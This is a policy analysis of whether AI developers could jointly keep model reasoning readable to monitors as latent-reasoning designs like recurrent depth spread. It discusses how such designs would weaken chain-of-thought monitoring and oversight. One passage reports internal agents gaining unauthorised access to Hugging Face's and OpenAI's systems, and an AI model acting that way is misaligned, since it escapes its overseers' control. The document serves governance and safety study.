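Recurrent depth shows how fast an alternative to readable reasoning can spread. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, February 2025) described a model with only eight distinct layers. The model runs the middle four about 32 times before writing each token, so it works like a model with 132 layers. The researchers came from universities, research institutes and a US national laboratory, and had enough computer time for only one large training run. They released the finished model, the code and the training data.

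Companies soon built their own versions. ByteDance's Ouro applies a stack of 48 layers four times, and Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, applies 22 layers twice. At the start of September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). Later that month, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka traced this line of work and noted that OpenAI had not confirmed the design, though he thought the report was very likely correct.

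If it is correct, the method went from a university paper to a leading commercial product in about 19 months. OpenAI must have chosen the design some time before the release, so the true delay was shorter. But OpenAI may not have needed the paper. The basic idea appeared in *Universal Transformers* in 2018, and Geiping and colleagues say that researchers have rediscovered it in every decade. Measured from 2018, the idea took eight years to reach a leading product, although it was public throughout. Publication made it possible for developers to depart from the shared design, but they waited until they expected the change to be worthwhile.

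The size of the saving from looped transformers is uncertain. Kahn reports that they have matched standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing. Raschka describes a stricter comparison, called SMELT, which gave both designs about the same computing per token, the same number of parameters and the same memory for earlier text. The estimated saving in training was 6.8 to 18 percent.

By Roodman's figure, the cost of AI performance halves in a little over three months. At that rate, an 18 percent saving equals about one month of ordinary progress, and a 90 percent saving equals about eleven. This conversion is rough because Roodman measured the price of using models, while SMELT measured the computing needed to train them.

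### How far behind open-weight models are

Even if every frontier developer agreed to keep reasoning readable, somebody else could download an open-weight model and retrain it to reason internally. McLeish and colleagues did this to small models using a few percent of the original training compute. Developers can't recall a model's parameters after releasing them. How much such a conversion would matter depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

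Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on 3 December 2026 by counting the days since a closed model first matched each one's score on a general index. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters a month earlier, and no better open-weight model had appeared since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

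Other measures give similar or longer delays. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the delay at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a delay of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

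Public tests may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident. All these estimates also start from the date a closed model went on sale, when its developer may already have had it for months.

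The delay measures ability, so it doesn't show how fast any particular method spreads. An open-weight developer may match a closed model's score without knowing how the closed model works. But the delay does show how large an advantage an outsider would need to break a consensus at the frontier. A developer four months behind that adopted a method worth one month would still be three months behind, and the leaders could ignore it. A method worth eleven months would put it seven months ahead. On SMELT's estimate, the open-weight field poses little threat to a shared choice among the leaders, but the highest savings Kahn reports would make it a serious threat.

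### Frontier developers now publish less

The assumption that AI research is published openly fits the field in 2017 better than it fits the leading companies today. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which 80 were released without their training code and only four with fully open training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models.

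The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers out of 100 on what they disclose, also fell, from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Stanford, 2025). Part of the fall comes from new criteria and from four newly added companies, which all scored in the bottom half. But Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, and Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) found companies most secretive about training data, the computing used for training and how people use their models. The index covers much more than training methods, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

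Google DeepMind has also introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, according to Fortune (2026). Open-weight models trail the leading models by less than six months on average, so a paper could come out after followers had already caught up with the model it describes.

John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies how research works, looked for papers led by staff at 317 private AI companies that had reached valuations of more than $1 billion. More than half of the companies had none, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026). Eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. These figures understate how much the companies publish, because Ioannidis didn't count blog posts or technical reports, where many AI companies announce their work.

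AI companies have a reason to keep their discoveries secret. A drug company can publish a discovery and still own it through a patent, but some researchers think AI companies gain little by disclosing theirs. They cite the transformer, which Google described in a public paper in 2017 and patented in part. Google's competitors built an industry on it without paying.

This only partly weakens the premise, because companies aren't the only source of rival methods. University researchers still publish, and companies got recurrent depth from them. A company can still keep secret how to make a method work at the largest scale. This secrecy may delay its competitors by months, but they will know from the open literature roughly where to look.

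### How methods spread without papers

Staff carry knowledge between companies. They may not take documents with them, but they remember which experiments failed. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60 percent went to three competitors (25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI), according to figures from the research firm Zeki that Fortune reported.

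DeepMind has tried to slow the spread of its secrets through departing staff. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that bar some of them from working for competitors for up to a year, on full pay. Followers trail by about four months, so a year is long enough for most secrets to become outdated. But California doesn't enforce such contracts, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there.

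Information also leaks. The public learned of Astra's reported design from The Information about two days before OpenAI released the model. Competitors can learn from such a report that a well-funded company found the method worth using at full scale, even if the report doesn't explain how to build anything. That may be the most valuable thing to know about a method that has been in the literature for years.

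A competitor can also learn from a model's outputs. American companies and the US government have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, partly by copying their written reasoning. Kahn points out that reasoning which never appears as text is harder to copy, which gives developers another motive to abandon readable reasoning. The motive is weak, though, because a developer can keep the reasoning readable for its own monitors and hide it from customers. OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since its first reasoning model.

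Secrecy slows the spread of rival methods, but it also makes it harder to tell who has adopted them, which is a problem for anyone trying to maintain a shared choice. Without the leak, OpenAI's competitors might have kept assuming that Astra had an ordinary design.

### The unilateralist's curse

The fourth premise is about the number of developers. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why this number matters in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When each member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, and each decides alone whether it would do good, the most optimistic member will take it, even if all of them mean well. A larger group is more likely to include somebody whose optimism is badly mistaken.

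Suppose that moving to latent reasoning would do more harm than good, but that developers can only estimate this, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the harm is about 1.64 times the standard deviation of the errors, each developer has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the move is a good idea. Each therefore stays with probability 0.95. If they decide independently, all N of them stay with probability 0.95^N, so the chance that at least one leaves is

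1 − 0.95^N.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one leaves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

Developers also make the decision again with each generation of models. Five developers over three generations make fifteen decisions, and if those are independent too, the chance of at least one departure is 54 percent.

Developers probably don't decide independently. They read the same papers, hire one another's staff and answer to similar investors, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. This makes a departure less likely, but more likely to include all of them. If they always agreed, the chance of a departure would be 5 percent however many developers there were. For an intermediate case, suppose there is a 4 percent chance of a result that leads all five to leave, and that otherwise each has about a 1 percent chance of leaving by itself. Each developer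 still has a 5 percent chance of leaving, but the chance that at least one leaves falls from 23 to 9 percent. In almost half of those cases, all five leave at once.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's remedy is for members of the group to defer to one another. A developer that is keener to act than the others should treat that as evidence that it is wrong, much as the winner of an auction should suspect that it has bid too much. This is good advice for a developer that cares about the overall result and has misjudged it, but it doesn't deter one that has correctly worked out that leaving would be profitable.

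Assuming that developers decide independently also leaves out how the others would react if one abandoned the shared choice. The 23 percent is the chance that at least one developer does so, and that ends the shared choice only if the others have to follow.

### When the others have to follow

In this example, two developers, A and B, each earn 10 units a year while both keep reasoning readable. If only one stops, it can offer a cheaper or faster product. It gains 2 units and the other loses 5. The gain is smaller than the loss because the developer that stops has to cut its prices to win customers. Any developer that stops also loses some earnings because of, for example, lost monitoring tools, harder debugging or a fine. In the first table, this loss is 1 unit. Each cell lists A's earnings first.

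| | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 10, 10 | 5, 11 |
| **A leaves** | 11, 5 | 9, 9 |

If B stays, A earns 11 by leaving and 10 by staying. If B leaves, A earns 9 by leaving and 5 by staying. Leaving is better for A either way, so it is A's dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both leave and earn 9 although each would earn 10 if both stayed.

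Now raise the cost of leaving from 1 unit to 3:

| | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 10, 10 | 5, 9 |
| **A leaves** | 9, 5 | 7, 7 |

A does better by matching B's choice. If B stays, A gets 10 by staying and 9 by leaving. If B leaves, A gets 7 by leaving and 5 by staying. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it has two stable outcomes, one in which both developers stay and one in which both leave.

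The first developer to leave gains 2 units, and the two tables differ because the cost of leaving is less than that gain in one and more in the other. If the cost is under 2, each developer does better by leaving, whatever the other does. Between 2 and 5, each developer stays if the other does. Above 5, a developer stays even if the other has left. A law or a contract could therefore protect readable reasoning by deterring the first developer from leaving, even if it is too weak to hold a developer whose competitor has already left.

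In the second table, A still needs to trust B to stay. If A thinks B will stay with probability p, staying is worth 10p + 5(1 − p) to A and leaving is worth 9p + 7(1 − p), so staying is better only if p is above two thirds. Suppose there are more developers, each leaves independently with probability 5 percent, and a departure by any of them hurts A as much as B's would. With five developers, there is an 81 percent chance that the other four all stay, so A stays. With twenty, the chance that the other nineteen all stay is 38 percent, so A leaves. A stays if there are eight developers but leaves if there are nine, even though each developer is just as reliable in both cases.

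A shared choice can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma, because developers compete year after year. Suppose that, with the payoffs in the first table, A leaves the shared choice and B follows four months later. A earns at a rate of 11 for four months and 9 for the other eight, an average of about 9.7 over the year. It would have earned 10 by staying if B had stayed too. If B took nine months to follow, A would average 10.5 and do better by leaving.

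The fast spread of methods can therefore help keep a shared choice in place, contrary to the third premise. But this requires competitors to notice that a developer has left the shared choice and to be able to reproduce what it did. A company that hides its design and training recipe gets a longer head start, so the decline in publication makes leaving first more attractive.

### Rivals' progress and rivals' methods

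*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how the number of teams and the information they have affect a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. An unsafe AI causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A team values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a team values a rival's safe win no more than a disaster.

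Suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can just win by cutting its own safety to slightly below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will cut its safety to win if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ / e.

The leader therefore limits its safety level to Δ / e. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), its AI has a 20 percent chance of being safe. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance rises to 50 percent.

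More teams make the race more dangerous because the two most capable teams are likely to be closer together. If the capabilities of N teams are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the leader is ahead by 1/(N + 1) on average, which is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. The race is safer when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because cutting safety then only somewhat improves a team's chance of winning. In that case, at full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 1/N.

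| Number of teams | Chance the winner's AI is safe if nobody knows any capability | Average chance if everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 17% |

The percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, because they depend on the model's extreme assumptions of one race, one winner and no second chance. The relation between a narrow lead and weak safety applies more generally, and leads in AI are narrow. Stanford HAI (2026) put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of its Chinese competition in March 2026.

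The finding about information is consistent with the two-developer game because the two involve different kinds of information. In the race model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, so a team that is slightly behind knows how much safety it would have to give up to win. In the two-developer game, A stays partly because B would notice if it left, which requires B to know which method A is using. Frontier developers know a lot about their rivals' capabilities, because independent testers score each new model soon after its release, but less and less about their rivals' methods. A shared choice would be easier to keep if they knew more about methods and less about capabilities. A disclosure rule meant to protect readable reasoning should therefore require developers to report how a model reasons, including how much of its reasoning happens outside the text, but need not cover the next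 model's expected performance.

### How many developers are at the frontier

Many organisations can train a capable model, but far fewer can train one of the best. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* says that a handful of companies and research labs build the most powerful systems. The AI newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models and many more of open-weight models.

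National counts are similarly concentrated. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's report, 50 came from the United States, 30 from China and five from South Korea. France, Canada, Britain and Hong Kong had one each. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42. These are counts of models, including many that were never close to the frontier, so they are a poor guide to how many developers would have to agree.

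Epoch AI's index gives a closer estimate of how many developers would have to agree. Among models released by May 2026, those from four American companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) scored above 155. Those from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai scored about 150 to 152, roughly four months behind by Epoch's conversion. Adding xAI, DeepSeek and Amazon gives ten companies. Between four and ten would therefore have to agree, depending on how far behind a developer must be before the others can ignore it.

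That is probably fewer than the railway companies that changed gauge together in 1886. It is also near the threshold between eight and nine developers in the example above, although the exact threshold depends on invented payoffs. The fourth premise therefore holds for the field a few months behind the frontier but not for the frontier, where the number of developers doesn't by itself make a shared choice impossible.

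### Why two countries are harder than ten companies

The Southern railways had a cartel that could punish a company that broke an agreement. American and Chinese AI developers have no equivalent. The United States can fine an American company for abandoning readable reasoning, and China can do the same to a Chinese one, but neither can penalise the other's companies in the same way. In the two-developer game, each government would have to make leaving less attractive to its own developers and trust the other to do the same.

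Each also has reasons to hesitate. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the White House doesn't want to lose the American lead over China. That attitude corresponds to high enmity in the race model, where the more the teams dread each other's victory, the less safety a given lead supports. Two American companies may compete fiercely for customers and still prefer each other's success to a disaster, but governments that see AI as a source of military power may be less relaxed about a foreign rival. The accusations of distillation are another reason to hesitate.

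Compliance would be difficult to check. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared limits on AI with the Cold War treaties that capped numbers of missiles. Each side could count many of the other's missiles by satellite, but an inspector would need access to a model or its code to find out how many times the model runs its layers. Companies guard both from competitors in their own country, and would have more reason to guard them from a foreign government.

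Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI systems improve their successors would be harder still. A commitment to readable reasoning isn't on his list. Like the speed limit, it would restrict how developers build their best models, not only what customers do with them. But a country that kept the commitment might lose very little if SMELT's estimate of the saving from looping is about right.

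American developers could try to maintain a shared choice without China. Their agreement would cover all four companies at the top of Epoch's index but leave out Moonshot, whose best model was about three months behind in December 2026. If Moonshot moved to latent reasoning and gained the equivalent of one month, the American companies would still lead and could keep their agreement. If it gained a little over three months, as a halving of costs would imply, it would catch up. It might then release the model's parameters, and American customers could run the model themselves.

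## Whether AI lacks a certifying gate

An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until a regulator has certified the design. The fifth premise, that AI has no such gate, is too strong as a general claim. China approves chatbots before the public can use them, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two models off the market. But developers don't need any government's approval for the way a model reasons, so, as the premise concludes, they can give up readable reasoning without permission.

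### What a gate needs

A certifying gate can lock in a design only if a maker that lacks approval loses its sales. The rules must also specify either the design itself or a measurable property that rival designs lack. And the regulator needs the power to inspect the product, because otherwise a maker could secretly change the design.

A design standard specifies how something must be built, while a performance standard specifies the result it must achieve. A building code can require a brick wall of a certain thickness, or it can accept any wall that resists fire for two hours. For AI, a design standard might allow only text to return from the top of a model's layers to the bottom. A performance standard might require a monitor to catch at least 90 percent of planted misbehaviour while wrongly flagging no more than 1 percent of honest work.

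An inspector can check the design standard by reading the model's code. That standard would rule out recurrent depth and longer chains of latent reasoning, but it would also rule out any safer design that used them. The performance standard avoids that problem, but it protects readable reasoning only while other designs fail the test. If somebody invented a monitor that could interpret a model's internal numbers well enough, models with latent reasoning would pass too. People who value readable reasoning only as a means of oversight should welcome that result.

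### Models in use before their release

An airliner earns nothing until it can carry passengers, and an American reactor needs a permit before construction starts. An AI developer can use a model as soon as it works, having it write code, run experiments or help train its successor before any customer sees it.

A model can also do harm before it is released. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was running internally spent several days gaining unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, and of OpenAI itself. A regulator that examined models only when they were about to be released would have been too late to prevent this.

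OpenAI has since added its own gates at earlier stages. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says that GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI allowed its wider use inside the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The proposal is modelled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls it an aspiration for now.

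A check during training would work well for a rule about training paradigms, because the developer could still change the model's design without wasting the whole run. But OpenAI writes and marks these tests and can change them, so they can't assure a competitor that OpenAI will keep to a shared choice of paradigm.

### The European Union requires reports, not approval

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It doesn't need approval before selling the model.

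The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year, so the largest possible fine, 3 percent of revenue, would be about $2 billion. If a regulator held back a new model that would raise revenue by a tenth, a four-month delay would cost the company a similar amount, about $2.2 billion. But a developer risks the fine only by breaking the Act, which doesn't require readable reasoning.

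The Act's code of practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, comes closer to a certifying gate. Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each model that covers its architecture, its training method and how they manage its risks. The code also mentions chain-of-thought transparency as an emerging safety measure that developers might use. In 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models were. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes the code as turning that request into a filing to the AI Office.

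A signatory whose new model used latent reasoning would have to describe the change and justify its safety measures. The AI Office could object if it found the measures inadequate, but the move to latent reasoning would not in itself be a breach. Meta declined to sign the code when it appeared in July 2025, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in another way.

The full report goes to the AI Office, not to competitors, so it would help maintain a shared choice only if the Office published at least a rough measure of how each model reasons.

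The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and it largely exempts models that a company uses only for its own internal processes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian law, applies to models it has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

Someone who converts an open-weight model could avoid most of the duties too. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, people who modify a model generally take on its developer's obligations only if they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. McLeish and colleagues added recurrent depth to TinyLlama with about 3 percent of the computing used in its original training.

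### China has a gate for what chatbots say

Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. A 2024 technical standard requires at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 test questions to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it is supposed to refuse.

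China's test is a certifying gate, with a performance standard and a penalty for going without approval. Moonshot's best model was only 93 days behind the frontier in December 2026, so a gate doesn't necessarily leave a country's developers far behind. But the test mostly covers politically sensitive, illegal and discriminatory content, so a model that reasoned internally could pass it as easily as one that reasoned in text. The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

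### The United States can stop a model but has no published test

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which most other rules don't cover. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic takes in as revenue in eight minutes.

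Each company writes its own framework, so the law holds it to standards it chose. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of these documents against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to find out what they commit companies to. A company could promise in its framework to keep reasoning readable, and California could then penalise it for breaking the promise. The company could also rewrite the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

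At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It called for a voluntary framework in which the government could get access to leading models up to 30 days before their release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

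That reasonably describes the pressure on companies. After losing 19 days of sales, a developer would be reckless to release a powerful model without asking the government first. But an ordinary licensing system has published criteria, and an applicant who meets them can expect approval. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government was still withholding information about the framework in early November.

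Unpublished criteria could favour existing designs, since a cautious company might stick to the kind of model the government had already accepted. That doesn't seem to have happened with readable reasoning. OpenAI released Astra in September, three months after the action against Anthropic, reportedly with recurrent depth in part of the model. The government either didn't object to the design or didn't ask about it.

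### Promises, auditors and a standards body

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. Its four parts are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that ignored it might embarrass itself but would not break a law. Londono of the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, considers it in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves other questions about governing AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

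The signatories include the four American companies at the top of Epoch AI's index, but not Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

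The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards, and no date has been set for them to finish an audit. Each company also chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careful auditors could lose business to careless ones. Both articles come from people in the auditing business, who would benefit from strict rules about who can do the work, but they are right about the incentive, since a company that pays for an audit may prefer a lenient auditor. One remedy is California's AB 1405, a bill that would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. Lehane announced OpenAI's support for it in September, after the legislature passed it.

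None of the dated commitments concerns training paradigms. The companies could change that by including the same test of monitorability in their January standards. Their auditors could then tell each company whether the others were keeping to a shared choice, without revealing how anyone's models work. Such information makes cooperation easier in the two-developer game.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also discussed a permanent standards body. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the talks began before Dario Amodei publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) attributes the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July he proposed an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would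 test the most powerful systems before release.

Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. FINRA can act as a gate because federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so a broker it expels can't carry on that business. Without a similar law, an AI standards body could test models and publish the results, but a developer could refuse to join, or could leave after failing. The Southern railways' cartel didn't need such a law because railways need one another's track, but AI developers don't depend on one another in this way.

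Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a cartel in the name of safety. The worry is fair, since the organisation that coordinated the railways' change of gauge also kept freight rates up. Competition authorities could scrutinise an agreement not to use a cheaper method, even if its purpose was safety. A law could reduce that risk by defining what the companies may agree on and giving smaller developers a part in writing the rules.

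None of the main American or European arrangements meets all the requirements of a gate that could protect readable reasoning:

| Arrangement | Must anyone approve a model first? | Can an outsider inspect it? | Does it matter how the model reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No | Yes, the Commission | The developer has to report it |
| California's SB 53 | No | No, the state relies on reports | Only if the company's own framework covers it |
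| US testing framework and export controls | Not formally | Yes, if the company agrees | No published rule |
| Joint Commitment | No | Yes, an auditor that the company hires | Only if the company's own standards cover it |

### Whether control of chips could serve instead

A government that can't inspect every model might still control the chips developers need to train one. Advanced AI chips have few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The United States has used this concentration of suppliers to restrict exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times.

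Chip controls can determine who trains large models and how much computing they use, but they reveal almost nothing about the training paradigm, because the same chips run all the main alternatives. To an inspector who could see only total computing, McLeish and colleagues' converted TinyLlama would look much like the original model writing twelve times as much text. The inspector could tell them apart by also knowing how much text the model produced, but that would require access to the developer's operations as well as its chips.

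Rationing chips could even encourage developers to abandon readable reasoning. A company that can't buy more chips has a stronger reason to adopt any method that does more with the ones it has. Even the modest saving SMELT found from looping would then be worth more than the usual price of the chips saved.

Chip supply would be more useful as a means of enforcement. A government could let a company buy advanced chips only if the company admitted inspectors to check how its models reasoned. The inspectors would identify the company's paradigm, and the threat of losing future chips would give it a reason to comply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a related arrangement, a treaty that would require developers to accept audits above a computing threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

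This threat would work best on companies that were still growing. A developer could keep using the chips it already owned, and would need only a small fraction of them to convert an existing model. China could also supply its own developers with chips. DeepSeek reportedly used some Huawei chips for its V4 model, so the American government's influence over Chinese companies will shrink if Huawei's chips improve. Nvidia has signed the Joint Commitment, but none of the dated commitments limits whom it sells chips to.

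### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed something closer to a gate in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. The post argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and is meant as a starting point for shared safety standards. Under the proposal, progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, *People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). The first check would be about how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post.

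Earlier proposals usually focused on dangerous capabilities. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, suggested that developers test their models for such capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and other developers would pause related work until they had met certain safety conditions. Versions of the scheme ranged from voluntary pauses to legally required ones. A model that nobody could monitor could still pass if the tests found no dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's proposal would make monitorability a condition for continuing.

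OpenAI wants to use perplexity, among other measures, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For n tokens to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

If a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that came next, the product of those probabilities is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has urged other developers to adopt it as a common measure.

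Developers already calculate perplexity during pretraining, which is an advantage. But companies would have to use the same text, count tokens the same way, and make sure that nobody had trained on the text. Perplexity also reflects little of what models learn in later training, so a threshold based only on the pretrained model's perplexity would probably have missed the move from chatbots to reasoning models. For diffusion language models, developers can usually calculate only an upper limit on perplexity. A threshold would therefore have to rely heavily on the other measures.

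The proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or what evidence would pass the monitoring check, and OpenAI hasn't settled who would judge that evidence or who could order a pause. A company that has publicly accepted monitorability as a condition will find it harder to oppose a law that requires it, so Downes is too dismissive when he calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But until somebody fills in the details, the proposal makes it no harder to abandon readable reasoning. Those details will be hard to agree on. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) notes that thresholds already play a key part in AI regulation and risk standards, though it remains unclear which ones would be appropriate or how to set them.

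OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how the check is written. If Astra does use recurrent depth, a design standard that required all long reasoning to pass through text could rule out OpenAI's flagship model. A performance standard would allow it as long as OpenAI could monitor the model in another way. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) hopes to combine reading the chain of thought with monitors that examine a model's internal numbers. He also wants widely mandated safety bars for continued development, and suggests that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them, which would make the bars a real gate.

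### Whether to write a paradigm into the rules

A law that required readable reasoning would protect the paradigm in a way that market forces don't. As in the two-developer example, the penalty would only have to exceed what the first developer gains by leaving. The law could also create increasing returns. Once every developer had to keep its models' reasoning readable, more companies would build monitoring tools, auditors would learn to use them, and compliance would become cheaper. O'Keefe and Winter give a further reason for such a law, arguing that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, which must not be sacrificed for greater capability.

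The main objection is that legislators would be turning an early guess into law, much as American nuclear rules came to favour light-water reactors. The evidence for readable reasoning could weaken over time. Pachocki already reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought is diminishing. If the written reasoning stopped revealing much, the law would still make developers pay to produce it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes OpenAI's request for institutions that can "update standards over time".

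A badly drafted design standard would also be easy to evade. Suppose a law limited how many layers a model may use to produce each token. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers, all different. Geiping and colleagues' much smaller looped model passes each token through about 132 layers, counting repeats. A limit of 130 would allow Meta's model and ban theirs, though theirs is far less capable. A limit of 150 would allow both. If the law banned repeated layers instead, a developer could get the same depth by adding more distinct layers, which would take more memory.

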